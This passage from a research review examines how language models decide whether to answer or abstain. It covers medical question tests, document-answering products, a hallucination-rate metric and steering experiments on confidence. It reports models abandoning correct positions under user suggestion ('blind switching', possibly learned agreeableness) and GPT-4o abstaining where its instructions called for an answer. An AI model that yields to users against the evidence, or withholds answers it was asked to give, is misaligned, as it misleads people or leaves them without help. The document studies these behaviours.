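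GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the original questions, yet it abstained only half as often as GPT-4o. Its average stated confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% on the altered ones. It gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's stated confidence therefore gave readers some warning about most of its wrong answers, but, as in the experiments with stated penalties, lower confidence did not lead the model to abstain.

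The wording of the abstention option complicates these results. The option read "insufficient information", but the test had only removed the correct answer from the list. The question still contained the clinical facts a doctor would need to work out the answer. A model that worked it out might therefore have picked the nearest remaining option because "insufficient information" was untrue. The published figures for Llama 3 8B also conflict, since they show more highly confident wrong answers (82.8%) than wrong answers overall (79.8%).

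### Keeping an abstention when the user suggests answers

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used "None of the above", a natural reply to a list with no right answer, to test whether 17 models would keep an initial abstention as a conversation went on. The questions came from MedMCQA, MedQA (which follows the US medical licensing exam), and difficult real cases published in the JAMA medical journals.

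The researchers removed the correct answer and asked the model to choose between one wrong option and "None of the above". If the model abstained, they suggested another wrong option and asked whether it would keep its answer or switch. They continued until it switched or no wrong options were left. In a parallel test, the model first chose between a wrong option and the correct answer. If it chose correctly, the researchers suggested other wrong options in the same way.

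The table gives the share of all questions on which a model made the right choice at the start and kept it to the end.

| Model | Abstention kept: MedQA | JAMA | MedMCQA | Correct answer kept: MedQA | JAMA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 89.8% | 76.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 80.0% | 52.5% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.7% | 25.8% | 29.3% | 56.3% | 37.8% | 56.7% |
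| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 38.2% | 53.6% | 34.1% | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 25.0% | 19.8% | 22.7% | 41.0% | 38.9% | 42.0% |

GPT-5.2 did best, but it still ended up with a wrong answer on about half of the JAMA and MedMCQA questions. Most models stuck to a correct answer more reliably than to an abstention. One reason may be that a model that recognises the correct answer can compare each suggestion with it, whereas a model that has rejected one wrong option still has to judge each new one from scratch. Errors also compound, so a model that wrongly accepts one suggestion in five will keep its abstention through two suggestions only 64% of the time.

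Guo and colleagues also report how far these rates fall when a model sees the options one at a time instead of all together. The reported drops in abstention are unreliable because the column for abstention rates with all options shown together is identical to the column for accuracy on the original questions.

A model that never revised an abstention would score perfectly on sticking to its abstentions, but it would be of little use to a doctor who then suggested the right diagnosis. The researchers therefore also tested what happened when they followed an initial abstention with either the correct answer or another wrong one. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the correct suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94.4% and 53.0%. (These figures come from the paper's full results; its main text attributes some of them to MedQA.) Llama 3.1 8B had kept its abstentions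 more often than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, partly because it was less likely to switch at all. It accepted only 51.7% of the correct suggestions, compared with 93.4% for the larger model.

Guo and colleagues call it "blind switching" when a model accepts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, and they suspect that preference training has taught models to agree with users. Their clearest examples are three Qwen 3 models, but those results look more like random choice than agreement. A model that chose at random at each of the three steps in a four-option question would keep its first position 12.5% of the time. On MedMCQA, Qwen 3 32B kept its abstention on 12.1% of questions and the correct answer on 13.4%, although it got 70.3% right when it was given all the options together. A problem with the prompt format or how the researchers extracted the model's choices could produce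 the same pattern.

### Commercial products that answer from documents

Companies often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a product searches the company's documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Customers generally expect such a product to decline a question when the documents don't contain the answer.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three of these products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. They asked each product 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a checked selection of the SimpleQA questions that Kalai and colleagues used, and repeated the test three times. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one for each question. They also asked GPT-5.4, the model in OpenAI's product, the same questions without any documents.

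The scoring rule had an error penalty of 4, so answering was worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The researchers wanted to measure the products' ordinary behaviour, so they did not give the products this rule and applied it afterwards.

For 18 questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions to test whether a product would decline to answer, and they counted any answer as an error, even a correct one.

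| System and its model | Correct | Abstained | Correct among answers given | Answered when documents lacked the answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable | −1.933 |

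Of these tests, the one without documents most directly measures whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-5.4 answered 84% of the questions and got about a third of those right, far below the 80% accuracy the scoring rule required. When it could search the documents, it was right 98% of the time. OpenAI's product was reliable mainly because it had good sources, and GPT-5.4 did not make up for their absence by abstaining. The researchers had turned off the model's reasoning, so the result may not hold at its usual settings.

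The three products were about equally accurate when they answered. They differed much more in how often they declined when the documents lacked the answer. Google's product answered in 53 of 54 such trials, and 33 of those answers were correct, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. The other two usually declined. The small difference between them could easily be chance, since there were only 18 questions.

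CustomGPT.ai's product gave wrong answers to about 2% of the questions, much the same as OpenAI's, but because it abstained more often, it gave about eight fewer correct answers per 100. The documents contained the answers to most of the questions it declined. In 89% of those cases, the product's search failed to return any sources, so it was reasonable to decline. In the other 11%, it found sources but still abstained, though the sources may not have contained the answer.

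Do Rosario and colleagues also rescored the same answers with other penalties. OpenAI's product came first at every penalty from 1 to 9. At a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai's product overtook Google's, 0.645 to 0.588, which the researchers take as a sign of the disadvantage of answering almost everything. That reversal depends on counting 33 correct answers from Google's product as errors. If those answers and six similar ones from CustomGPT.ai's product count as correct, Google's scores about 0.70 and CustomGPT.ai's about 0.67.

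How a product is used determines whether a correct answer from outside the documents should count as an error. Someone checking a public fact may welcome such an answer. A lawyer asking what a client's contract requires needs an answer from the contract, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The researchers expect that a product that rarely declines to answer will make up answers in that situation, but they did not test private documents.

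All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclosed this, hid the products' identities from the models that graded the answers, and published the records. Their product came last of the three on the main score. OpenAI's and Google's products received a prompt with instructions to rely on the documents and wording for declining, but CustomGPT.ai's did not. Even with this prompt, Google's product almost never declined to answer.

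### What the latest models do when they don't know

The medical studies and the product test used models that are now at least one generation old. More recent figures come from a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy and released a harder version with 3,000 questions.

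The main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, which amounts to an error penalty of 1. It ranges from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. When the first version of the test appeared in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Leading models have improved a great deal since then, even though the questions have become harder.

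Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. The company calculates it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the proportion of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly. Multiplying it by the share of all questions the model did not get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly.

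Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% on the older questions and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, which were 32.8% of the total, so it got about 24% of all the questions wrong. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) mistakes the rate for a share of all questions, writing that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The share of all questions it gets wrong must be lower than 4.2%, because the rate leaves out the questions it gets right.

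A more knowledgeable model can have a worse hallucination rate while making fewer errors. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets six wrong and declines four. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it gave wrong answers to six of the 10 questions it didn't get right. A second model gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 33%, although it makes more than three times as many errors.

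The rate is more useful as a measure of what a model does when it lacks the answer, and the leading models differ widely on it. On the current questions, Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rate, 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2's accuracy and score imply a rate of about 57%. When they don't produce the right answer, Fable 5.2 gives a wrong one more often than not, while the two Gemini models almost always decline or give a partly correct one. Low abstention is therefore not common to all advanced models.

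Which behaviour is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With 79 correct answers and 12 errors per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 would score 43 points at a penalty of 3 but −29 at a penalty of 9. A less knowledgeable but more cautious model that got 50 right, got two wrong and declined the rest would have a hallucination rate of 4%. It would score 48 points at a penalty of 1, compared with Fable 5.2's 67, but 32 at a penalty of 9. This arithmetic assumes that the models don't change their behaviour, and Fable 5.2 might well abstain more if a prompt stated the higher penalty.

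A small change in how readily a model answers can leave its main score unchanged. Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the older questions right, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about two more correct answers and about two more wrong ones, so the two models had the same score. If each error were penalized by more than 1 point, Fable 5 would have scored higher.

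A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On the older questions, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking of models now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with accuracy making up 10% of the total and the hallucination rate 5%. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so it would earn the full 5% but none of the 10% for accuracy.

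## Whether a model's internal confidence drives its decision to abstain

A model may decline a question because its confidence is low or because the question resembles ones it was trained to refuse. An abstention rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. To do that, researchers need to measure the model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, then change that confidence and see whether abstention changes too.

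Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence influences whether it abstains. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, asking each to answer with a single number and no written reasoning. However, the models used their confidence imprecisely, and GPT-4o often abstained when its instructions called for an answer.

### Four phases on the same questions

The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones by adding three wrong options: a plausible one, a less plausible one and an unrelated one. A question about who won an engineering award in 2010, for example, offered the winner, two other scientists and "Golden Gate". The experiment had four phases:

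1. The model chose one of the four options and could not abstain. The researchers took the probability it gave to its choice, after rescaling, as its confidence.
2. The model saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. The prompt told it to abstain if no answer was clearly correct, but gave no confidence threshold.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activity while it answered, to raise or lower its confidence.
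4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

Measuring confidence in the first phase avoids a circular result, because once a model can abstain, the probabilities it gives to the answers may already reflect its decision. In the final phase, GPT-4o's confidence while applying a threshold had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, and the threshold itself had a correlation of only 0.11, because the instruction had already lowered or raised the confidence. With confidence from the first phase, the correlations were similar in size, at −0.69 for confidence and 0.63 for the threshold.

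### Which questions the models declined

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of all the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%.

The researchers then fitted an equation to predict whether GPT-4o would abstain on each question. Ten extra percentage points of first-phase confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. With all the predictors on a common scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99, compared with about 0.1 each for question difficulty, the strongest measure of wording and topic, and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

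The tenfold difference is partly due to how rough the other measures were. The ten measures of wording and topic captured only 23% of the variation in the researchers' numerical representation of the questions. The Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions, which therefore scored zero. Difficulty was a better measure because it came from 20 runs of GPT-4o with the options in different orders. But it added almost nothing once the equation included confidence.

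Confidence also left a lot unexplained. On a measure of fit where 0 means the predictors don't help and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106, and all the predictors together scored 0.139. Gemma's internal activity in the first phase still predicted which questions it would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77, after the researchers accounted for both its token-probability confidence and its stated confidence. They don't know what extra information that activity contains.

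The fitted equation also gives an implicit threshold, the confidence at which a model is as likely to abstain as to answer. The table shows this threshold for all four models, along with the error penalty that would make it the right one. Accuracy when answering is the share of the model's answers that are correct.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention option | Abstained when allowed | Accuracy when answering | Implicit threshold | Matching error penalty |
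|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% | 0.6 |

The published coefficients put GPT-4o's halfway point, the confidence at which it abstains half the time, at about 77% when the equation includes all the predictors, but at about 56% when it includes only confidence. The higher figure is more plausible. GPT-4o's average confidence was close to its 64% accuracy, and it abstained on more than half of the questions, so its halfway point was probably above that average.

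None of the models switched abruptly from abstaining to answering at its implicit threshold. GPT-4o sometimes answered when its confidence was well below its 77% threshold and sometimes abstained when it was well above, which made its abstentions less useful. It gave about 34 fewer correct answers and 23 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than in the first phase. It would have scored better by answering every question if the error penalty was below about 1.5, and by answering none if the penalty was above about 2.2. Its confidence tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones (AUROC 0.75), so it could have supported better choices.

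### Raising and lowering confidence from inside

A link between low confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other. Something else about a question, such as an unfamiliar name, could lower a model's confidence and separately make it abstain. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it is working. This requires access to the model's inner workings, so they used Gemma, whose weights are public. They proceeded in four steps:

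1. They found 25 questions on which Gemma gave its chosen answer a much higher probability than the abstention option, and 25 on which the gap was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy.
2. They recorded Gemma's activations for each question at the end of the prompt, just before it answered. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model passes on to the next.
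3. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. The result, called a steering vector, is a list of numbers representing the difference between the two states.
4. While Gemma answered 500 other questions, they added the vector to its activations at one layer to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. They repeated this at different layers and strengths.

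Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. These are averages for steering at layers 30 to 40 of Gemma's 62 layers, where the effect was largest.

Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than it changed its accuracy. Between the two steering extremes, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. About half of the additional answers were correct. Even without steering, Gemma's confidence only weakly predicted whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.63.

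### How much of the effect passed through confidence

The vector could have changed Gemma's confidence, or it could have changed the decision rule, making Gemma more or less likely to abstain at the same confidence. The researchers estimated the size of each effect with mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of an intervention among the intermediate steps it may pass through. They attributed 67% of the vector's effect to shifted confidence and 26% to a changed decision rule.

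There was also a direct effect, which passed through neither route and was equal to about 39% of the total. The three figures add up to more than 100% because the equations for a yes-or-no outcome are not additive, so the figures are not shares of a whole.

Mediation analysis assumes that the intermediate step comes before the outcome and that no unmeasured factor influences both. The researchers controlled the steering, so they can be sure it changed abstention, but they did not control the shift in confidence separately. If the vector also contained a general tendency to decline, that tendency could have both lowered Gemma's confidence in the answers and made it abstain, and the analysis would have attributed the whole effect to confidence. Adjusting for question difficulty left the estimate at 71%, but it can't rule out unmeasured factors.

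The way the researchers defined the shift in confidence is a bigger problem. They subtracted the change in the probability of the abstention option from the change in the probability of the best answer. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than every answer. The supposed cause was therefore a change in the same gap that determined the outcome, so the two were almost certain to be closely linked. The 67% figure shows that steering moved probability between abstaining and answering, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Gemma consulted an estimate of its chance of being right.

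### Whether the vector represents confidence

The steering vector has a similar weakness. The researchers chose the questions used to derive it partly by how likely the model was to abstain, so it may represent the model's readiness to abstain as well as its confidence.

Vectors that have little to do with confidence can also change how often a model abstains. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built three vectors for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, each from 64 pairs of prompts that were identical except for a word or phrase. The first set of pairs contrasted questions about real and invented things, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. The second contrasted clear and ambiguous questions, and the third contrasted harmless and harmful requests.

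Adding any of the three vectors at some of the middle layers made the model decline more of the prompts it should have answered. Each vector corresponds to one reason for abstaining but also affected abstention for the other two, whereas random vectors had no effect. For example, a vector taken from harmful requests can influence whether a model declines an ambiguous question, although a request's harmfulness has nothing to do with how likely an answer is to be right. Itai and colleagues conclude that the vectors share a component. They didn't test Gemma or a vector based on confidence, but their results show that a vector's effect on abstention isn't enough to establish that it represents confidence.

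Kumaran avoided part of this problem in a follow-up experiment with Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered each question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Kumaran then used a separate prompt to ask it whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Using activations from just after the answer, before that prompt, Kumaran built one vector from high and low stated confidence and another from high and low token-probability confidence. The model had not yet been given the option to abstain, so the probability of that option could not have affected either vector.

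The two vectors overlapped, so Kumaran removed their shared part and steered with what remained of each. Both still changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. Lowering stated confidence raised abstention above its normal rate of about 15%, while raising it had a smaller effect, perhaps because the rate was already low. These results are better evidence than the original steering experiment that confidence-related signals cause abstention. They do not show that those signals are estimates of whether an answer is correct, and Kumaran argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

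### Following an instructed threshold

In the final phase of the original study, the prompt stated a confidence threshold. It told GPT-4o to judge, without writing anything down, how likely its answer was to be correct on a scale of 0 to 100. The model was to give its answer if the figure was above the threshold, or reply "5" if it was below, to consult an "oracle", a model that knows all the correct answers.

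Raising the threshold made all four models abstain more, and at any given threshold they abstained more when their first-phase confidence was lower. For GPT-4o, the threshold and confidence had effects of almost the same size. The researchers summarised each model's behaviour with a fitted rule, which can be written as

probability of abstaining = σ((t − (aC + b)) / s).

The instructed threshold is t and first-phase confidence is C, both in percent. The function σ converts any number into a probability, which is 50% at zero and higher for positive numbers. The weight a is how far the threshold must rise to offset one extra point of confidence. The constant b is a fixed bias towards answering or abstaining, and s measures how gradually the model switches between them. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have a weight of 1, no bias and an abrupt switch, so it would abstain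 whenever C was below t.

GPT-4o had a weight of 1.8 and a strong lean towards abstaining. With 80% confidence, it was as likely as not to abstain at a threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. The weight and the 46% threshold together imply a value of about −98 for b. The threshold at which GPT-4o would abstain half the time is then about 64% at 90% confidence and 82% at complete confidence, so it was too cautious at every confidence level. By the same rule, it had an even chance of withholding an answer with 54% confidence at a threshold of zero, where the prompt called for an answer to practically everything.

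The switch was also very gradual. GPT-4o's published coefficients put s at about 31 points. When GPT-4o is 80% confident, the rule predicts that it would abstain about 24% of the time at a threshold of 10% and 81% of the time at a threshold of 90%. If it followed the instruction, it would never abstain in the first case and always abstain in the second. Raising the threshold by 10 points increased accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 points.

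The other models had different weights:

| Model | Weight on confidence | Halfway threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |

Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as close to the ideal, but the published halfway thresholds for DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen omit the fitted rule's term for question difficulty. Including that term for a question of average difficulty raises Qwen's threshold only slightly, to about 70%, but raises Gemma's to 62% and DeepSeek's to 96%. DeepSeek would therefore be too willing to answer such questions.

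GPT-4o abstained more often than the stated threshold required, whereas Wang and colleagues found in RiskEval that models kept answering as the penalty rose. The difference may be partly because abstaining earned nothing in RiskEval, while in the threshold phase it meant asking for help from a source that is always right, apparently without penalty. That would be a good reason to ask more often than the threshold required. GPT-4o's caution is also measured against the researchers' rescaled confidence, which the model never saw. If its own unstated estimate of its chances of being right was lower, it may have followed the instruction more closely than this comparison suggests.

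### How widely the findings apply

The researchers tested five models but left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when it was free to do so. The exclusion was statistically reasonable, since 40 abstentions in 1,000 questions give little to analyse, but it removed the model that behaved most like those in RiskEval. The finding that confidence predicted abstention "in every case" therefore covers only models that abstained fairly often, and it doesn't explain why Llama rarely abstained.

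Llama's result is more striking because the prompt encouraged caution. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, along with the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." A different prompt would probably have produced different implicit thresholds. In the follow-up study, Kumaran removed a similar warning from the abstention prompt, and the models generally abstained less.

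Gemma's response to instructed thresholds also depended on wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80% and on about a third above that, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers tested 20 paraphrases of the prompt written by another model. At a threshold of 100%, thirteen of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions. For the main experiment, the researchers used the one that made it abstain on every question.

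The chosen prompt slightly reworded the original instructions, for example by asking to "access an oracle LLM for help" instead of seeking its advice. Gemma can evidently take account of a threshold, because its abstention rate rose with the threshold and fell with confidence. A prompt that merely made it abstain more would not have produced this pattern. But the researchers selected the prompt for its success at the highest threshold, so the results show what Gemma can do with favourable wording. A user who wrote a single prompt might have found that Gemma barely responded to the threshold.

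The questions tested recall, and the models answered without reasoning first. Kumaran's follow-up included four reasoning models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B, and four question sets, some with expert-level problems. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained 5 to 26 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after correct ones, so their abstentions were at least partly selective. Kumaran used steering only on Gemma 4 with its reasoning turned off, so the causal evidence doesn't extend to reasoning models.

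No phase of the original study changed the penalty for a mistake. The final phase varied the confidence threshold for abstaining, which should depend on the penalty, but it gave the model the threshold instead of having the model work it out. The study shows that models can use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but it did not test whether they require more confidence before answering when more is at stake.

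### How confidence can matter when penalties don't

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain without adjusting for the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model declines every question on which its confidence is below 40%, whatever the prompt says about scoring. Its confidence determines which questions it declines, but its abstention rate will be the same whether the penalty is 1 or 100.

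Gemini 3 Flash was one of the ten models in RiskEval whose abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. In Kumaran's follow-up, which had no stated penalty, it abstained more often on questions it had answered wrongly. The comparison is rough because the prompts and most of the questions differed, but it suggests that abstaining selectively and responding to stakes are separate abilities.

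Gradual switching might explain part of the flat response. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 raises the correct threshold only from 91% to 99%. A model that switched as gradually as GPT-4o did would abstain at most about seven percentage points more often, which could be hard to see on a graph. But RiskEval also used penalties as low as 0.1, where the threshold is 9%. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 10 should have had a large effect, since under GPT-4o's fitted rule, abstention at 80% confidence would rise from about 23% to 81%.

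Wang and colleagues compared models' decisions with their stated confidence, and they suggest that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better. This could explain why a model answers a question despite stating low confidence. But it can't explain why abstention stays level as penalties rise, unless the internal probability happened to rise with them, even though accuracy and stated confidence did not.

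Models more likely struggle to convert the penalty into a confidence threshold. Kumaran and colleagues told models to compare their confidence with a given percentage, whereas RiskEval left models to work out the percentage from the penalty. A model that can compare two percentages may fail to make that conversion, or may not attempt it while answering a question. The studies also differed in their models, questions and what abstaining meant, and neither tested the same model with a penalty and the equivalent percentage in separate prompts.

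## What a stated confidence figure measures

Wang and colleagues compared models' choices with the models' stated confidence, assuming that this confidence estimates the chance that an answer is correct. If it reflects something else, a model that states 70% confidence and answers when the penalty for errors calls for at least 91% may not be contradicting its own estimate. Kumaran tested the assumption by comparing how well stated confidence predicts whether an answer is correct with how well it predicts whether the model will later stand by that answer.

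### Committing to an answer or withholding it

The experiment used three separate prompts:

1. The model answered a multiple-choice question.
2. It saw the question and its answer again, and rated how likely the answer was to be correct.
3. It saw them once more and chose either to give the answer to a user or to reply "I don't know".

The first two prompts did not mention abstaining, so the model could not anticipate that choice when it gave its rating. It also could not simply look up its rating when choosing, because the third prompt did not include it.

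Kumaran ran this on Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, with reasoning off. The models answered four-option SimpleQA questions, as in the earlier four-phase experiment, and ten-option science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model rated its confidence both with one of ten labels and with a number from 0 to 100. For comparison, Kumaran calculated token-probability confidence from the first step.

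The main measure was the decision-truth gap:

AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness.

On SimpleQA, Qwen 3's numerical confidence predicted which answers the model would withhold (AUROC 0.88) much better than which answers were correct (0.63). Its token-probability confidence predicted correctness (0.73) slightly better than withholding (0.67).

| Questions and model | Gap, labelled confidence | Gap, numerical confidence | Gap, token probabilities |
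|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: Gemma 3 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA: Gemma 4 | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA: GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA: Qwen 3 | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro: Gemma 3 | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro: Gemma 4 | +0.18 | Not usable | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro: GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen 3 | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Median | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

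Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro are not usable because almost 99% of them were 100.

The gaps for stated confidence are large mainly because it predicted correctness poorly. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.65 with labels, against 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. At predicting abstention, the two were within 0.03 of each other in six of the eight cases. Token probabilities did much better for GPT-4o on SimpleQA (0.84 against 0.71).

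### A noisy estimate or a readiness to commit

Stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even when it is an honest estimate of correctness, so a positive gap between the two does not by itself show that it measures something else. Suppose a model roughly estimates its chance of being right, states that estimate, and withholds every answer rated below 70%. The stated figure then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness less well because some answers rated 80% are wrong and some rated 60% are right.

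Kumaran tried to distinguish this account from one in which stated confidence also includes a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. Kumaran used token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence that an answer is right. For each model and question set, Kumaran predicted stated confidence from this measure and subtracted the prediction, leaving the part that token probabilities don't account for. Kumaran argued that if the first account is right, this remainder is only noise and should predict nothing. If the second is right, it should predict abstention but not correctness.

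The results fitted the second account. With labelled confidence, the remainder predicted abstention in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64), but its median for correctness was about chance (0.49). When Kumaran reversed the procedure and removed stated confidence from token probabilities, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

However, the test does not fully rule out the first account. If a model withholds an answer whenever its rough estimate falls below a threshold, errors in that estimate also affect the decision. The model is more likely to withhold an answer it underrates, so the remainder would predict abstention on this account too. The test rules out only errors that affect the rating but not the decision, such as a slip in choosing the label.

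The rating and the decision must therefore share some influence that token probabilities miss and that is only weakly related to whether the answer is right. That influence could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is right. A model that overrates its knowledge of football would give its football answers high ratings and stand by them, without being right any more often. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. "Readiness to commit" describes what the figure predicts best, but the experiment doesn't establish what the model is estimating.

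Kumaran also emphasizes cases where the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that higher values went with more wrong answers. Subtraction alone can cause this. When many ratings are identical, subtracting more from the answers with higher token probabilities ranks those answers in reverse order. For example, nearly all of Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, and the remainder had an AUROC of 0.215. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79, and reversing their order would give 0.21. Labelled ratings can be distorted in the same way because they have only ten possible values. The distortion would also lower the AUROC for abstention, so it can't explain why the remainder predicted abstention.

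Stated confidence also predicted abstention better than correctness in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning on. Across four question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, this held in 15 of 16 cases, with a median AUROC gap of 0.16. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, gpt-oss-120B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for abstention and 0.77 for correctness. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, where its confidence ratings hardly varied.

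The gap in these models is harder to interpret. Token probabilities were available in only seven cases, and in four of those they identified correct answers less well than stated confidence did, so they are a poor stand-in for evidence of correctness. The models also had their own reasoning in context both when rating an answer and when deciding whether to give it. A doubt in that reasoning could have lowered the rating and prompted the abstention.

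### What the activations contain

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that three models, including Gemma 3, form the information behind a confidence rating around the time they answer, store it just after the answer, and retrieve it when a prompt asks for a rating. Kumaran therefore examined the activations of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 just after the answer, before the prompt about abstaining. Kumaran tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that combines activations in a weighted sum, could predict the later decision, and whether another could predict correctness.

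In Gemma 4, the probe for the decision reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the probe for correctness reached 0.66. In Gemma 3, the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. Some difference is expected because correctness depends partly on facts a model may not have. The models chose their outputs without randomness, so their decisions depended only on the prompt and their own workings.

At the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had answered, the probe for its decision scored only 0.68. Just after the answer, the probe's readings fell into two clusters, the smaller containing 15.7% of the answers. Gemma 4 later withheld 15.3%. Something close to a yes-or-no sorting was therefore already present before the prompt offered a choice.

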